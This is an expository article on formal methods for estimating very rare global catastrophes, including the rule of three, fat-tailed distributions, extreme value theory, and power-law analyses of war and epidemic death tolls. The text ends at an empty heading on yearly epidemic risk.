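# Reasoning about very rare, high-impact events in catastrophic risk research: the formal tools and where they break down

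## Why very rare disasters need formal methods

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Many surveys set the threshold at 10% of the world population, now more than 800 million people. Possible causes include asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions, nuclear war, pandemics and accidents with new technologies. Researchers in this field study how likely such events are and what people should do about them. Baum (2019), in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, traces the field's modern scientific form to the 1940s, when researchers began to study the threat from asteroids. In the same decade, scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, examined whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

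The most extreme dangers studied in the field are existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Existential Risks* (2002) as those that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Modern global civilization has never suffered either kind of catastrophe, so researchers cannot count past cases and have to estimate the probability some other way.

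### The limits of experience and intuition

People manage most dangers by trial and error. Poisonous foods, car accidents, earthquakes and influenza have all struck many times, and Bostrom observes that this long experience has shaped both human instincts and human institutions. But trial and error works only if somebody survives the error with the means to correct it, and nobody survives an extinction. Lesser disasters can also leave the people they hit unable to adapt. For example, a bankrupt insurer cannot reprice its policies, and a people destroyed by genocide cannot prepare for the next one. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan making the same point about evidence, that apocalyptic predictions "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once".

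Intuition is a poor substitute for formal methods, partly because strong emotion can make people neglect the odds. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people how much they would pay to avoid some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock in an imagined experiment. The median offer was $7 among participants told the chance was 1% and $10 among those told it was 99%. When the threatened harm was a $20 penalty instead, the offer at 99% was about 18 times the offer at 1%. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), who recount these figures in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, call this pattern probability neglect, in which people attend to how bad an outcome is and barely to how likely it is. They expect people to overreact to small, vivid risks as a result.

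The effect may be less general than that. Those shocks were imaginary, whereas *A shocking experiment* (2007) gave people choices between lotteries over real shocks and found that they weighted the probabilities much as people do when they stand to lose money. Perhaps people neglect probability mainly when they price a single frightening prospect with no other odds to compare it with, though that is how most people encounter a rare disaster.

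Intuition is also a poor guide to the size of a harm. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked visitors to two shopping malls how much they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating waterfowl were dying. They told each visitor that this would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and got more than 280 usable answers for each number. The mean offers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 for all three. Saving a hundred times as many birds raised the mean offer by a tenth, a difference that was not statistically significant.

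Exxon had reason to welcome this result. It paid for the work after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when a similar survey might have set the damages it owed. Defenders of such surveys concede that insensitivity to scale occurs, but argue that better questionnaires can avoid it. The question was also about ducks, and people may respond differently to human deaths. Still, if respondents can overlook a hundredfold difference between two versions of a question, it would be rash to rely on intuition alone to compare a disaster that kills ten million people with one that kills a billion.

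Intuition can exaggerate rare dangers that are easy to imagine and underrate those that nobody has lived through. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes people on flood plains who refuse flood insurance even at heavily subsidized prices. A 1962 study he cites suggested that they cannot picture a flood worse than those they remember, so they prepare for nothing worse than the last one. Calculating the risks is appealing because intuition errs in both directions, and simply marking down every rare danger would not correct it.

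### Probability, expected value and the tail

The word probability has more than one meaning, and two of them matter here. On the first, a probability is a frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a radium atom, whose chance of decaying within a year is roughly 0.0004: of 10,000 such atoms, about four will go. On the second, a probability is a degree of belief, the confidence that a person has in a claim, such as that it will rain this week. Degrees of belief change with evidence according to Bayes' theorem,

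P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where H is the hypothesis, E the new evidence, and P(H) the prior, meaning the confidence held before the evidence came in.

The two notions of probability can give very different answers, as the bomb builders' fear of igniting the atmosphere shows. Physicists now know that the explosion could not have ignited the air, so the frequency of such fires, over any number of tests, would have been zero. Yet before anyone had done the calculation, a reasonable person could not have been sure. Bostrom argues that people must act on the second, subjective notion because it is the only one available when they have to decide. Beard and colleagues, who reviewed 67 published estimates across 13 kinds of hazard, report that degrees of belief dominate research on existential risk, while frequencies remain more common in public health. They warn that when data are sparse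 the answer depends heavily on the choice of prior, which would hardly matter if data were plentiful.

A probability distribution lists the possible outcomes and divides the total probability of 1 among them. Take an invented disease. In any one year, suppose, there is a 90% chance that it kills nobody, a 9% chance that it kills 100,000 people and a 1% chance that it kills ten million. The expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

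0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 100,000 + 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 109,000 deaths a year.

The figure of 109,000 deaths is the yearly average over a very long run of years, and no single year will bring that number. More than nine-tenths of it comes from the last term, which represents an outcome expected about once a century. That outcome is in the tail, the part of the distribution that covers the most extreme results. In a fat tail, probabilities fall so slowly as event size grows that a few extreme events can dominate the total.

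The mathematician Timothy Gowers applied this arithmetic to human extinction in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He wrote that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. About 8.3 billion people are alive, and 0.001 × 8.3 billion is 8.3 million.

The 0.1% has to be a change in the probability itself, say from 5% to 4.9%. Cutting a 5% risk by 0.1% of its own size would save 415,000 lives in expectation, a twentieth as many. The eight million is an average, since the effort has a one in a thousand chance of saving everyone and otherwise changes nothing. The figure also counts only people now alive. Bostrom notes that counting future generations as well multiplies the harm by a further factor, which depends on how heavily one discounts the future. Some decision theorists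 deny that expected value should govern choices when the probabilities are small enough.

There is an older worry about where the 0.1% comes from. The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used the word risk for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, by calculation or from past statistics. Fire insurance is like this: nobody knows which house will burn, but the insurer knows roughly how many will. Knight kept the word uncertainty for cases in which nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is close to unique. Most global catastrophes fall on the side of uncertainty. (Later writers speak of deep uncertainty when the parties cannot settle even the model or the values at stake.)

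Knight observed that people turn their opinions into odds even when they cannot measure them, and that for someone facing a single isolated case, it makes no practical difference whether the odds are measurable. But few cases are isolated. A merchant who misjudges one venture has others, and over a lifetime the errors partly cancel. The only exception Knight allowed was a decision that stakes a person's whole fortune or life. Extinction is the same exception for a whole species. Expected value is usually defended on the grounds that it comes out right on average over many bets, so this defence is weakest for the events with the largest expected losses.

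### What a quiet record can rule out

A long stretch without disaster feels like evidence of safety, and the strength of that evidence can be calculated exactly. Surgeons have made good use of this calculation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a formula from the statistician Hanley, now usually called the rule of three, to surgeons who reported no deaths in their series of keyhole operations.

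Let p be the chance of the event in one trial, and suppose that the trials are independent and that p stays the same throughout. The chance of n quiet trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the luckier a clean record would have to be. To find the value at which such a record becomes a one-in-twenty fluke, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

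p ≈ 3/n.

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability p is about 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues advise using this shortcut when n is above 30. For example, 300 operations without a death are compatible with a death rate as high as 1%.

The same test applies when each trial is a year. The world has gone some 80 years since 1945 without a nuclear war, and 3/80 is 3.75%, so the record alone does not rule out an annual chance of almost 4%. The table shows results for several candidate values under the same assumptions.

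| Annual chance of the event | Chance of 80 quiet years | Chance of at least one event in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 2% | 20% | 87% |
| 3.75% | 5% | 98% |
| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.9% |

The 80 quiet years are evidence against an annual chance of 10%. They do little to distinguish 0.1% from 1%, even though an event in the coming century would be unlikely at 0.1% and more likely than not at 1%. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 quiet years.

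Some industries can gather trials faster. In *Science and Its Limits*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg noted that the world's light-water nuclear reactors had run for some 1,500 reactor-years since the Three Mile Island accident without another core melt. He calculated that if 500 reactors ran without a melt until 2000, this would show with 95% confidence that the chance of a melt was no higher than 1 in 3,000 per reactor-year. This is the rule of three applied to about 9,000 reactor-years. Five hundred reactors supply 500 trials a year, whereas human civilization supplies only one.

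Even the 3.75% figure assumes that the annual chance is constant and that each year is independent of the last. Neither assumption fits the history well. Arsenals, alliances and warning systems have changed a great deal since 1945, so the annual chance has changed too, and a bad year makes the next one more dangerous. Events that would leave no observers pose a further problem, because anyone who looks back will find no such event in the record, however likely it was.

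The limit is also not a best estimate, and the record alone is not enough to produce one. After 80 years without an event, a Bayesian who started by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible will put the chance of an event next year at 1 in 82. The Jeffreys prior, another standard "neutral" starting point, gives 1 in 162. This sort of conflict is one reason *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* urges analysts to put what they know about the hazard into the prior. For nuclear war, that would include crises, false alarms and the workings of command systems.

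### Estimating and choosing

The tools of this field are used to estimate probabilities and to help people make decisions based on them. A tool that works for one purpose may not work for the other.

A decision can be good even when the estimate behind it is wrong. Baum gives the example of switching off the light when leaving a room. This slightly reduces the risk from global warming, saves money and takes almost no effort, so it would still be the right choice if the estimate of the climate risk were off by a factor of ten. Few large decisions can tolerate such an error. When a decision does depend on the estimate, it matters that an expert's calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable*.

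A good estimate can also fail to settle a decision. In Baum's example, nuclear disarmament might make a major war less severe but more probable. Someone who knew both effects exactly would still have to decide how to weigh a likelier war against a worse one. The analysis may also never reach anyone who can use it. Baum observes that most agencies that manage risk have a mandate for local and more frequent hazards, and that the leaders of nuclear-armed states seldom frame their decisions in terms of risk analysis.

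Giving a decision-maker an upper limit as a cautious estimate of risk can lead to errors. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such conservatism can backfire in later calculations, and argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such limits. Suppose a health ministry can afford to prepare for only one of two equally deadly diseases, neither of which has yet caused an epidemic. Doctors have watched for the first for 40 years and the second for 300. The rule of three correctly gives upper limits of 7.5% and 1% on the yearly chance of an epidemic. These limits differ only because doctors have watched for one disease longer than the other, so a ministry that prepares for the disease with the higher limit may well choose the less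 dangerous one.

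## The mathematics of fat tails and extreme values

The rule of three uses only the fact that a hazard has not yet struck. Many hazards have struck, though never on the scale of a global catastrophe, and the sizes of those past events are also evidence. Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample and extrapolates beyond them. The reliability of the extrapolation depends mostly on how fast probabilities shrink in the tail.

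### Thin tails and fat tails

Human height has a thin tail. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* reports that the tallest man on record measured 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. The ratio between the populations of the largest and smallest American towns is at least 150,000. Heights roughly follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. A normal variable lands more than 3 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above its mean about once in 740 draws, and more than 6 above it about once in a billion, which is more than a million times rarer.

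Fat tails often follow a power law. Above some minimum size u,

P(X > x) = (u/x)^α,

where α is the tail exponent. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^α, however large x already is. With an exponent of 2, an event twice as large is only four times rarer, and this holds for the step from one million deaths to two million just as it does for the step from 1,000 to 2,000. (Newman and some others quote the exponent of the probability density, which is larger by one.)

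The exponent also determines whether the distribution has a finite mean. Each doubling of size doubles the harm and divides the probability by 2^α, so it multiplies the contribution to the mean by 2^(1−α). If α is above 1, the contributions shrink and add up to a finite mean of αu/(α − 1). If α is 1 or less, every doubling contributes at least as much as the one before, so the mean is infinite. The variance depends on squared sizes, so by the same reasoning it is infinite when α is 2 or less.

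| Tail exponent α | An event twice as large is rarer by a factor of | Mean size of events above u | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1.5u | finite |
| 2 | 4 | 2u | infinite |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 3u | infinite |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 11u | infinite |
| 1 | 2 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | infinite | infinite |

Some published exponents for real disasters fall in the bottom rows. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents, around 0.7 for some windstorm losses and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses. Researchers have also reported exponents below 1 for wars and epidemics.

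### Why a sample average is usually too low

Any real record has a finite average, even if the distribution behind it has an infinite mean. Newman explains that when the mean is infinite, the average can change enormously from one sample to the next. The largest of n events grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α). If the exponent α is 0.5, a record twice as long typically has a largest event four times as big. That one event makes up much of the total, so the average roughly doubles instead of settling as more data are collected.

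When α lies between 1 and 2, the true mean exists, but a sample average will usually fall short of it because much of the mean comes from events too rare to appear in a typical record. Nassim Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives the example of the "80/20" distribution, with an exponent of about 1.13, in which 92% of observations fall below the mean. A formula in *On the law of homogeneous stable functionals* (2015) implies that even the average of a large sample falls below the true mean with a probability close to 1/α, which is two-thirds for an exponent of 1.5 and 91% for an exponent of 1.1.

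The errors cancel over many records because the few that contain a giant event overestimate the mean by a wide margin, but a researcher usually has only one record. For exponents below 1, a single record is still more likely to underestimate the mean, even if the population is finite and so has a finite mean. In one such case, *Sampling from naturally truncated power laws* (2009) puts the chance that a sample average exceeds the population average at about (2/π)√(m/M), where m is the sample size and M the population size. A sample of 1% of the population would overestimate the mean only about 6% of the time.

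Longer records improve estimates of the average less when tails are fat. Under a normal distribution, four times as many observations halve the typical error of the average. With a tail exponent α between 1 and 2, the error shrinks as n^(1/α − 1), so halving it takes eight times as many observations when α is 1.5 and about 400 times as many when α is 1.13. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo state in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) that at 1.13 it would take 10^14 observations to match the reliability of 30 normal ones. This looks much too high. A shortcut in Taleb's *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) produces such numbers by assuming that the average keeps improving as slowly as it does between the first observation and the second. The scaling rule above implies a few million observations, which is still more than any kind of disaster has supplied.

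Taleb and colleagues conclude that forecasts of the mean are useless in practice for any tail exponent up to about 2.5. They are more hopeful about estimating the exponent, which takes far fewer events.

### Two theorems about extremes

Nobody knows the true distribution of earthquake losses or epidemic deaths, but two theorems make extrapolation possible by showing that very different distributions have tails of the same few shapes.

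The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is about block maxima, such as the largest flood in each year. Let M_n be the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. Suppose that, after subtracting a suitable number b_n and dividing by a suitable positive number a_n, the distribution of M_n settles towards a limit as n grows, and that the limit is not a single fixed value. Then, apart from a shift and a change of scale, that limit must be

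G(x) = exp{−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)},

for some value of the shape parameter ξ (with exp(−e^(−x)) taking its place when ξ is 0). The central limit theorem makes a similar promise about sums, most of which approach the normal distribution whatever their ingredients.

The sign of ξ separates three kinds of tail. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law with exponent α = 1/ξ, and the limit is a Fréchet distribution. Thin-tailed distributions such as the normal have ξ = 0, and their limit is the Gumbel distribution. If ξ is negative, the limit is a Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper bound.

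Block maxima waste data, since the second-largest flood of a bad year may exceed the largest of a quiet one. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem covers every event above a high threshold u. Under essentially the same conditions, as u rises, the amount by which an event Y exceeds u approaches the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(Y − u > y | Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

ξ is the same shape parameter as before, and σ is a scale parameter that depends on the threshold. When ξ is 0, the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/σ). The mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 1 or less.

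Both theorems describe limits. Neither gives the height at which a threshold is high enough, or guarantees that a real record reaches it.

### From a threshold to a return level

Statisticians call an analysis based on the second theorem "peaks over threshold". It has three steps.

The analyst first chooses a threshold u that is high enough to exclude ordinary events, which do not follow the limiting law, but low enough to leave sufficient data for estimation. A common check is to plot the average excess over each candidate threshold, which should become a straight line where the generalised Pareto distribution begins to fit. Chen and Wang warn that this check fails when the mean is infinite. Analysts can also refit the model at many thresholds and look for a range where the estimate of ξ stays steady.

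The next step is to fit ξ and σ to the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed data most probable. For a pure power law there is a quicker method, the Hill estimator:

α̂ = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/u).

The estimate α̂ of the tail exponent is one over the average of ln(x/u), where x is the size of each of the n events above the threshold u. Its standard error is about α̂/√n. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, suggest using at least 50 events. When the threshold was also unknown, they found that locating it well took about 1,000 tail events in a deliberately hard test.

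Finally, the analyst reads off a return level. The T-year return level is the size that the largest event of a year has a 1-in-T chance of exceeding. If λ events a year pass the threshold on average, then for large T it is approximately

x_T = u + (σ/ξ) × [(λT)^ξ − 1].

Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, show how much estimates of extremes depend on the first step, choosing a threshold. They used 35 methods of choosing it to estimate the 100-year level of daily summer rainfall in Padua, from 3,311 daily totals above 2 mm recorded between 1878 and 2016. The 14 methods built on the generalised Pareto distribution gave estimates between 108 and 125 mm. The other 21, mostly based on the Hill estimator, gave estimates between 48 and 348 mm. The lowest estimate cannot be right, since 45 days in those 139 summers brought more than 48 mm. The highest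 came from a threshold of only 16 mm, so 548 fairly ordinary wet days counted as extremes.

The close agreement among the 14 fits offers limited reassurance, because a 100-year level lies within the range of a 139-year record. Their estimates of ξ run from 0.07 to 0.24. Extending the two fits at these extremes to a 10,000-year level gives about 210 mm and 400 mm, so a gap of 15% has grown to nearly a factor of two. Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 threshold selection procedures and found none entirely satisfactory. They add that no correct threshold exists, because most distributions pass gradually into their tails.

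### Fifty epidemics

In an invented example, 50 epidemics in the past 100 years each killed more than 10,000 people. The threshold u is 10,000 deaths, the rate λ is 0.5 a year, and the Hill estimate of the exponent is 1.5. Its standard error is 1.5/√50, or about 0.21. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 1.08 to 1.92.

The mean size of an epidemic above the threshold is αu/(α − 1). The denominator gets very small as α approaches 1, so although this estimate of α looks reasonably good, the mean could be anywhere from about 2u to 13u. The table applies the same three exponents further into the tail. Its last column defines a global catastrophe as the death of a tenth of the world population, about 830 million people.

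| Tail exponent | Mean deaths per epidemic | 1,000-year return level | Yearly chance of a global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 21,000 | 260,000 | 1 in 5 billion |
| 1.50 | 30,000 | 630,000 | 1 in 48 million |
| 1.08 | 129,000 | 3.1 million | 1 in 430,000 |

The mean is uncertain by a factor of six, and the chance of a global catastrophe by a factor of about 12,000. Sampling error in one number produces all of this uncertainty, even on the generous assumption that the power law holds exactly from 10,000 to 830 million deaths.

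The figure of 13u is approximate, because the interval treats the error in the exponent as normal, which is only roughly true for 50 events. An exact calculation puts the upper end nearer 10u. However, a 99% interval based on the same normal approximation extends down to an exponent of 0.95, where the mean is infinite. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* argues that estimating the exponent first is still better than averaging the 50 death tolls directly, because the exponent partly accounts for large events that have not yet happened.

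*Stochastic Tail Exponent For Asymmetric Power Laws* (Taleb, 2016) proves that uncertainty about the tail exponent raises the expected mean, so plugging in the best estimate of 1.5 and reporting a mean of 3u gives too low a figure. If exponents of 1.2 and 1.8 are equally likely, the means are 6u and 2.25u, which average to about 4.1u. The average is above 3u because lowering the exponent from 1.5 to 1.2 adds 3u to the mean, while raising it to 1.8 subtracts only 0.75u.

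### When the theorems fail

The simplest versions of both theorems assume independent events. Real extremes often arrive in clusters, as when one storm brings three days of heavy rain or one pandemic comes in several waves. If the 50 epidemics were really ten pandemics with five waves each, the record would hold roughly as much information as ten independent events. The standard error would rise to 0.47, and the 95% interval for the exponent would run from about 0.6 to 2.4, extending well below 1, where the mean is infinite. A common remedy is to keep only the peak of each cluster. In simulations, Belzile and Davison found that ignoring dependence between successive observations badly biased the estimated return levels.

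The theorems also assume that every event comes from the same distribution. Belzile and Davison kept only the summer months for this reason, and treated 139 years of summers as alike for simplicity. Analysts can let the threshold or the parameters vary over time, but each added parameter must be estimated from the same scarce data. The problem is worse for longer return periods, since a 1,000-year level describes 1,000 years under the conditions of the record, and those conditions are unlikely to last that long. Taleb and colleagues argue that growing global travel has already made the historical intervals between pandemics a poor guide to present risk.

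Even with independent events and a constant distribution, convergence can be very slow. The excesses of a normal variable should approach the case ξ = 0, but so slowly that in practice a fit always gives a negative ξ, which implies a finite upper limit even though the normal distribution has none. Belzile and Davison are fairly unconcerned about this because a slightly wrong shape may still extrapolate well over a modest distance, but global catastrophes usually lie further from the data than that.

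Small samples make it hard to tell whether the tail is a power law. Clauset and colleagues generated three sets of 100 numbers, one from a power law, one from a lognormal distribution (in which the logarithm of the size is normally distributed) and one from an exponential distribution. On the logarithmic graph that researchers traditionally use to spot power laws, all three look roughly straight. The three distributions diverge sharply at larger sizes, and only the power law can have an infinite mean.

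No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean death toll is finite whatever exponent the data suggest. Capping the power law at the world population makes its mean finite too, but that mean still depends heavily on the exponent. With a threshold of 10,000 deaths and a cap of 8.3 billion, the mean is about 150,000 deaths if the exponent is 1 and about 18 million if it is 0.5.

*On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) offers a smoother method. It stretches the scale of measurement so that the upper limit moves to infinity, fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the stretched data, and converts the result back into a finite "shadow mean", so called because it is not visible in the data. The method still requires knowing the limit and estimating the exponent. Chen and Wang defend using infinite-mean models in a finite world, arguing that they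 often fit the data better and that imposing a bound can give unstable or misleading results.

The largest events may also have a different cause from the rest. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), the physicist Didier Sornette named such events dragon kings, "kings" for their size and "dragons" for their unusual origin. He argued that internal feedbacks in some systems occasionally amplify a large event into a far larger one, and presented evidence from six systems. The idea came from stock markets, where, according to *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024), extreme falls from peak to trough occur 10 to 100 times more often than the distribution of ordinary falls would predict. In a system with dragon kings, a model that fit the smaller events perfectly would still understate the danger.

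Few dragon kings have been shown beyond dispute. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) judges the evidence inconclusive in several cases and reports continuing debate over earthquakes. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, see clear evidence in many systems but concede that scarce data make this "a very delicate and difficult field". Dragon kings are hard to identify partly because ordinary power laws also produce large outliers. Under a power law with exponent α, the chance that the largest event in a sample is more than r times the size of the second largest is r^(−α). With an exponent of 1.5, the largest event will be over three times the size of the next in about one record in five, and over ten times in about one in thirty. A researcher who searches enough records will find some large gaps, so a claim that an event is a dragon king needs independent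 evidence of the mechanism that produced it.

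## What records of wars and epidemics show

Researchers have fitted power-law tails to the death tolls of wars and epidemics, and most of the tail exponents are below 1, which implies an infinite mean. They disagree about whether the danger has changed over time. The answer affects estimates of today's risk, because a curve fitted to the past describes the future only if the process behind the deaths stays the same.

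### Wars between states since 1823

In the 1940s Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that new wars break out at random, at a constant average rate. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tested both ideas on the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. The data come from the Correlates of War project, which measures a war's size by its battle deaths and includes only wars with at least 1,000. The largest is the Second World War, with 16.6 million.

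The 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law well. Clauset gives the exponent of the probability density as 1.53, so the tail exponent is 0.53. This means that doubling the size threshold reduces the number of wars above it by a factor of only about 1.4. The starting dates also fit Richardson's idea, with a new war every 1.91 years on average.

Clauset called a war large if it was in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. From 1823 to 1939 a large war began every 6.2 years on average. From 1940 to 2003 only five began, one every 12.8 years, a lull that many scholars call the long peace. To see whether chance could explain the lull, Clauset kept the real starting dates, gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 recorded sizes, and repeated this many times. The method for drawing sizes does not change in 1945, yet 62% of the simulated histories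 contain a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the long peace. About 11% contain a burst as violent as the years from 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began.

Clauset also ran the simulation forward and found that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, adds that even if no large war had begun after 2003, the trend would become significant only a few decades sooner. If the underlying process is constant, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century.

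The 62% figure allows the lull to fall anywhere in the 181 years. Someone with independent reasons to expect a change after the Second World War, such as the invention of nuclear weapons, could test the later period alone. If 24 large wars fall at random across 181 years, the chance that five or fewer land in the last 64 is about 10%. This is weak evidence of a change, and it slightly overstates the case for the long peace because the count starts just after the outbreak of the deadliest war on record.

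So the data neither establish a decline in war nor rule out a modest one. Clauset concedes that a small sample makes any such test weak. He told the magazine Nautilus that a model with information on who fought whom, where and why might make it possible to detect a decline sooner.

The fit also applies only up to a certain number of deaths. Extending it to 830 million battle deaths, a tenth of humanity, gives a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,700. But the data set counts only combatant deaths, and no war has involved anywhere near 830 million combatants. A war that killed that many people would have to kill mostly civilians.

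### The dispute over the decline of war

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that many kinds of violence have declined over the centuries and war between great powers has become less likely. Supporters of this view credit the spread of democracy, peacetime alliances, trade and international organizations.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, challenged it with a much longer record. They collected data on 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, counting both civilians and soldiers. The data included civil wars and some mass killings by dictatorships. For conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, they estimated a shape parameter ξ of 1.50, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.67. Conflicts with at least five million deaths began 93 years apart on average, and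 the gaps typically differed from that average by more than a century, so about sixty years without such a conflict is not unusual.

A few decades of relative peace are evidence against the highest rates of war, just as 80 years without a nuclear war are evidence against a 10% annual chance of one. Cirillo's claim in *Forecasting* (2020) that such a peace "means nothing statistically" is therefore too strong.

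Part of the dispute is about how to measure a war's size. Pinker uses the share of humanity killed, which makes old wars look much larger relative to recent ones. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed perhaps 13 million people when the world held about 240 million, equivalent to 390 million deaths among the 7.2 billion people alive in 2015. The Second World War, with 73 million deaths by the same count, scales to only about 230 million. By this measure, violence appears to have declined from a peak more than a thousand years ago.

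Clauset objects that scaling war deaths by world population assumes that every additional person adds equally to the violence of every war, which would mean that doubling Canada's population would intensify a war in Yemen. This is a good reason not to forecast wars that way. But a global catastrophe is defined by the share of humanity it kills, so the share is still a sensible measure of harm. The two sides can also both be right, because the share killed will fall if the distribution of absolute death tolls stays the same while the population grows.

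Some reanalyses of battle deaths disagree with Clauset. A statistics blog post from the University of Oslo used the same data and reached partly different conclusions. *Pi-Change* (2026) applied a new algorithm for detecting change points, the dates when the pattern in a series shifts, to combat deaths in conflicts of all kinds from 1816 to 2007, and found some support for the long peace. However, it specified 1914 and 1939, the years the world wars began, as likely change points in advance, which made the algorithm more likely to find a break where deaths were highest. Its results are therefore weaker evidence of a lasting decline than if the search had not been given those dates.

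Researchers would have more reason to trust the power law if they knew what produced it. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compared the battle deaths in each year of a war with those of the year before, for wars between 1946 and 2008. A tenfold rise was about as likely as a tenfold fall. Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very large, whereas interstate wars remained at risk of escalating further. A simulation built from the year-to-year ratios of battle deaths reproduced the sizes of civil wars. With more intense fighting, it also reproduced the sizes of interstate wars over the past 200 years. Versions without escalation produced too few large wars.

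This gives some reason to extend the curve for interstate wars beyond the data. But the evidence on those wars consists of 97 yearly ratios from 18 conflicts, none close to the scale of a world war.

A steady worldwide rate can also hide patterns between particular countries. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) found that the gaps between conflicts of the same two states follow a power law. Two states that fought recently are therefore more likely to fight again soon than two that have been at peace for decades.

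### Seventy-two epidemics

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) applied the method from their war study to 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The average death toll is 4.9 million and the median is 76,000.

To allow for the cap that the world population sets on deaths, they used the shadow-mean method, which starts by stretching each death toll Y into a "dual" value Z:

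Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)],

where H is the world population, then 7.7 billion, and L is the lowest toll considered. The conversion hardly affects any toll yet seen. The Black Death's 137.5 million deaths become 139 million. But 7 billion deaths would become 18 billion, and a toll equal to the whole population would become infinite.

For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, Cirillo and Taleb estimated ξ at 1.62, a tail exponent of about 0.62. The shadow mean above that threshold was 20.1 million deaths, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million. Only 25 epidemics are that large, so the standard error of ξ is 0.52 and its 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6. That interval includes values of ξ for which the mean is finite, so the evidence for an infinite mean is suggestive at best. They acknowledge this, but point out that the variance would still be infinite if ξ were somewhat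 smaller, which would make the sample average unreliable.

In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, Corral (2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a lognormal distribution, which always has a finite mean, fits them about as well. A power law is competitive with the lognormal only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than 350,000 deaths. The estimated tail exponent also rises with the threshold, as it would if the true distribution were lognormal.

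For global catastrophes, the choice between a power law and a lognormal matters less than the choice of threshold, the death toll above which the curve is fitted. Corral's lognormal gives an epidemic with more than 1,000 deaths about a 0.3% chance of killing 830 million people, and Cirillo and Taleb's curve gives about 0.4%. A power law that Corral fitted from 33,000 deaths upward, with a tail exponent of 0.344, gives nearly 2%.

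### The yearly chance of an extreme epidemic

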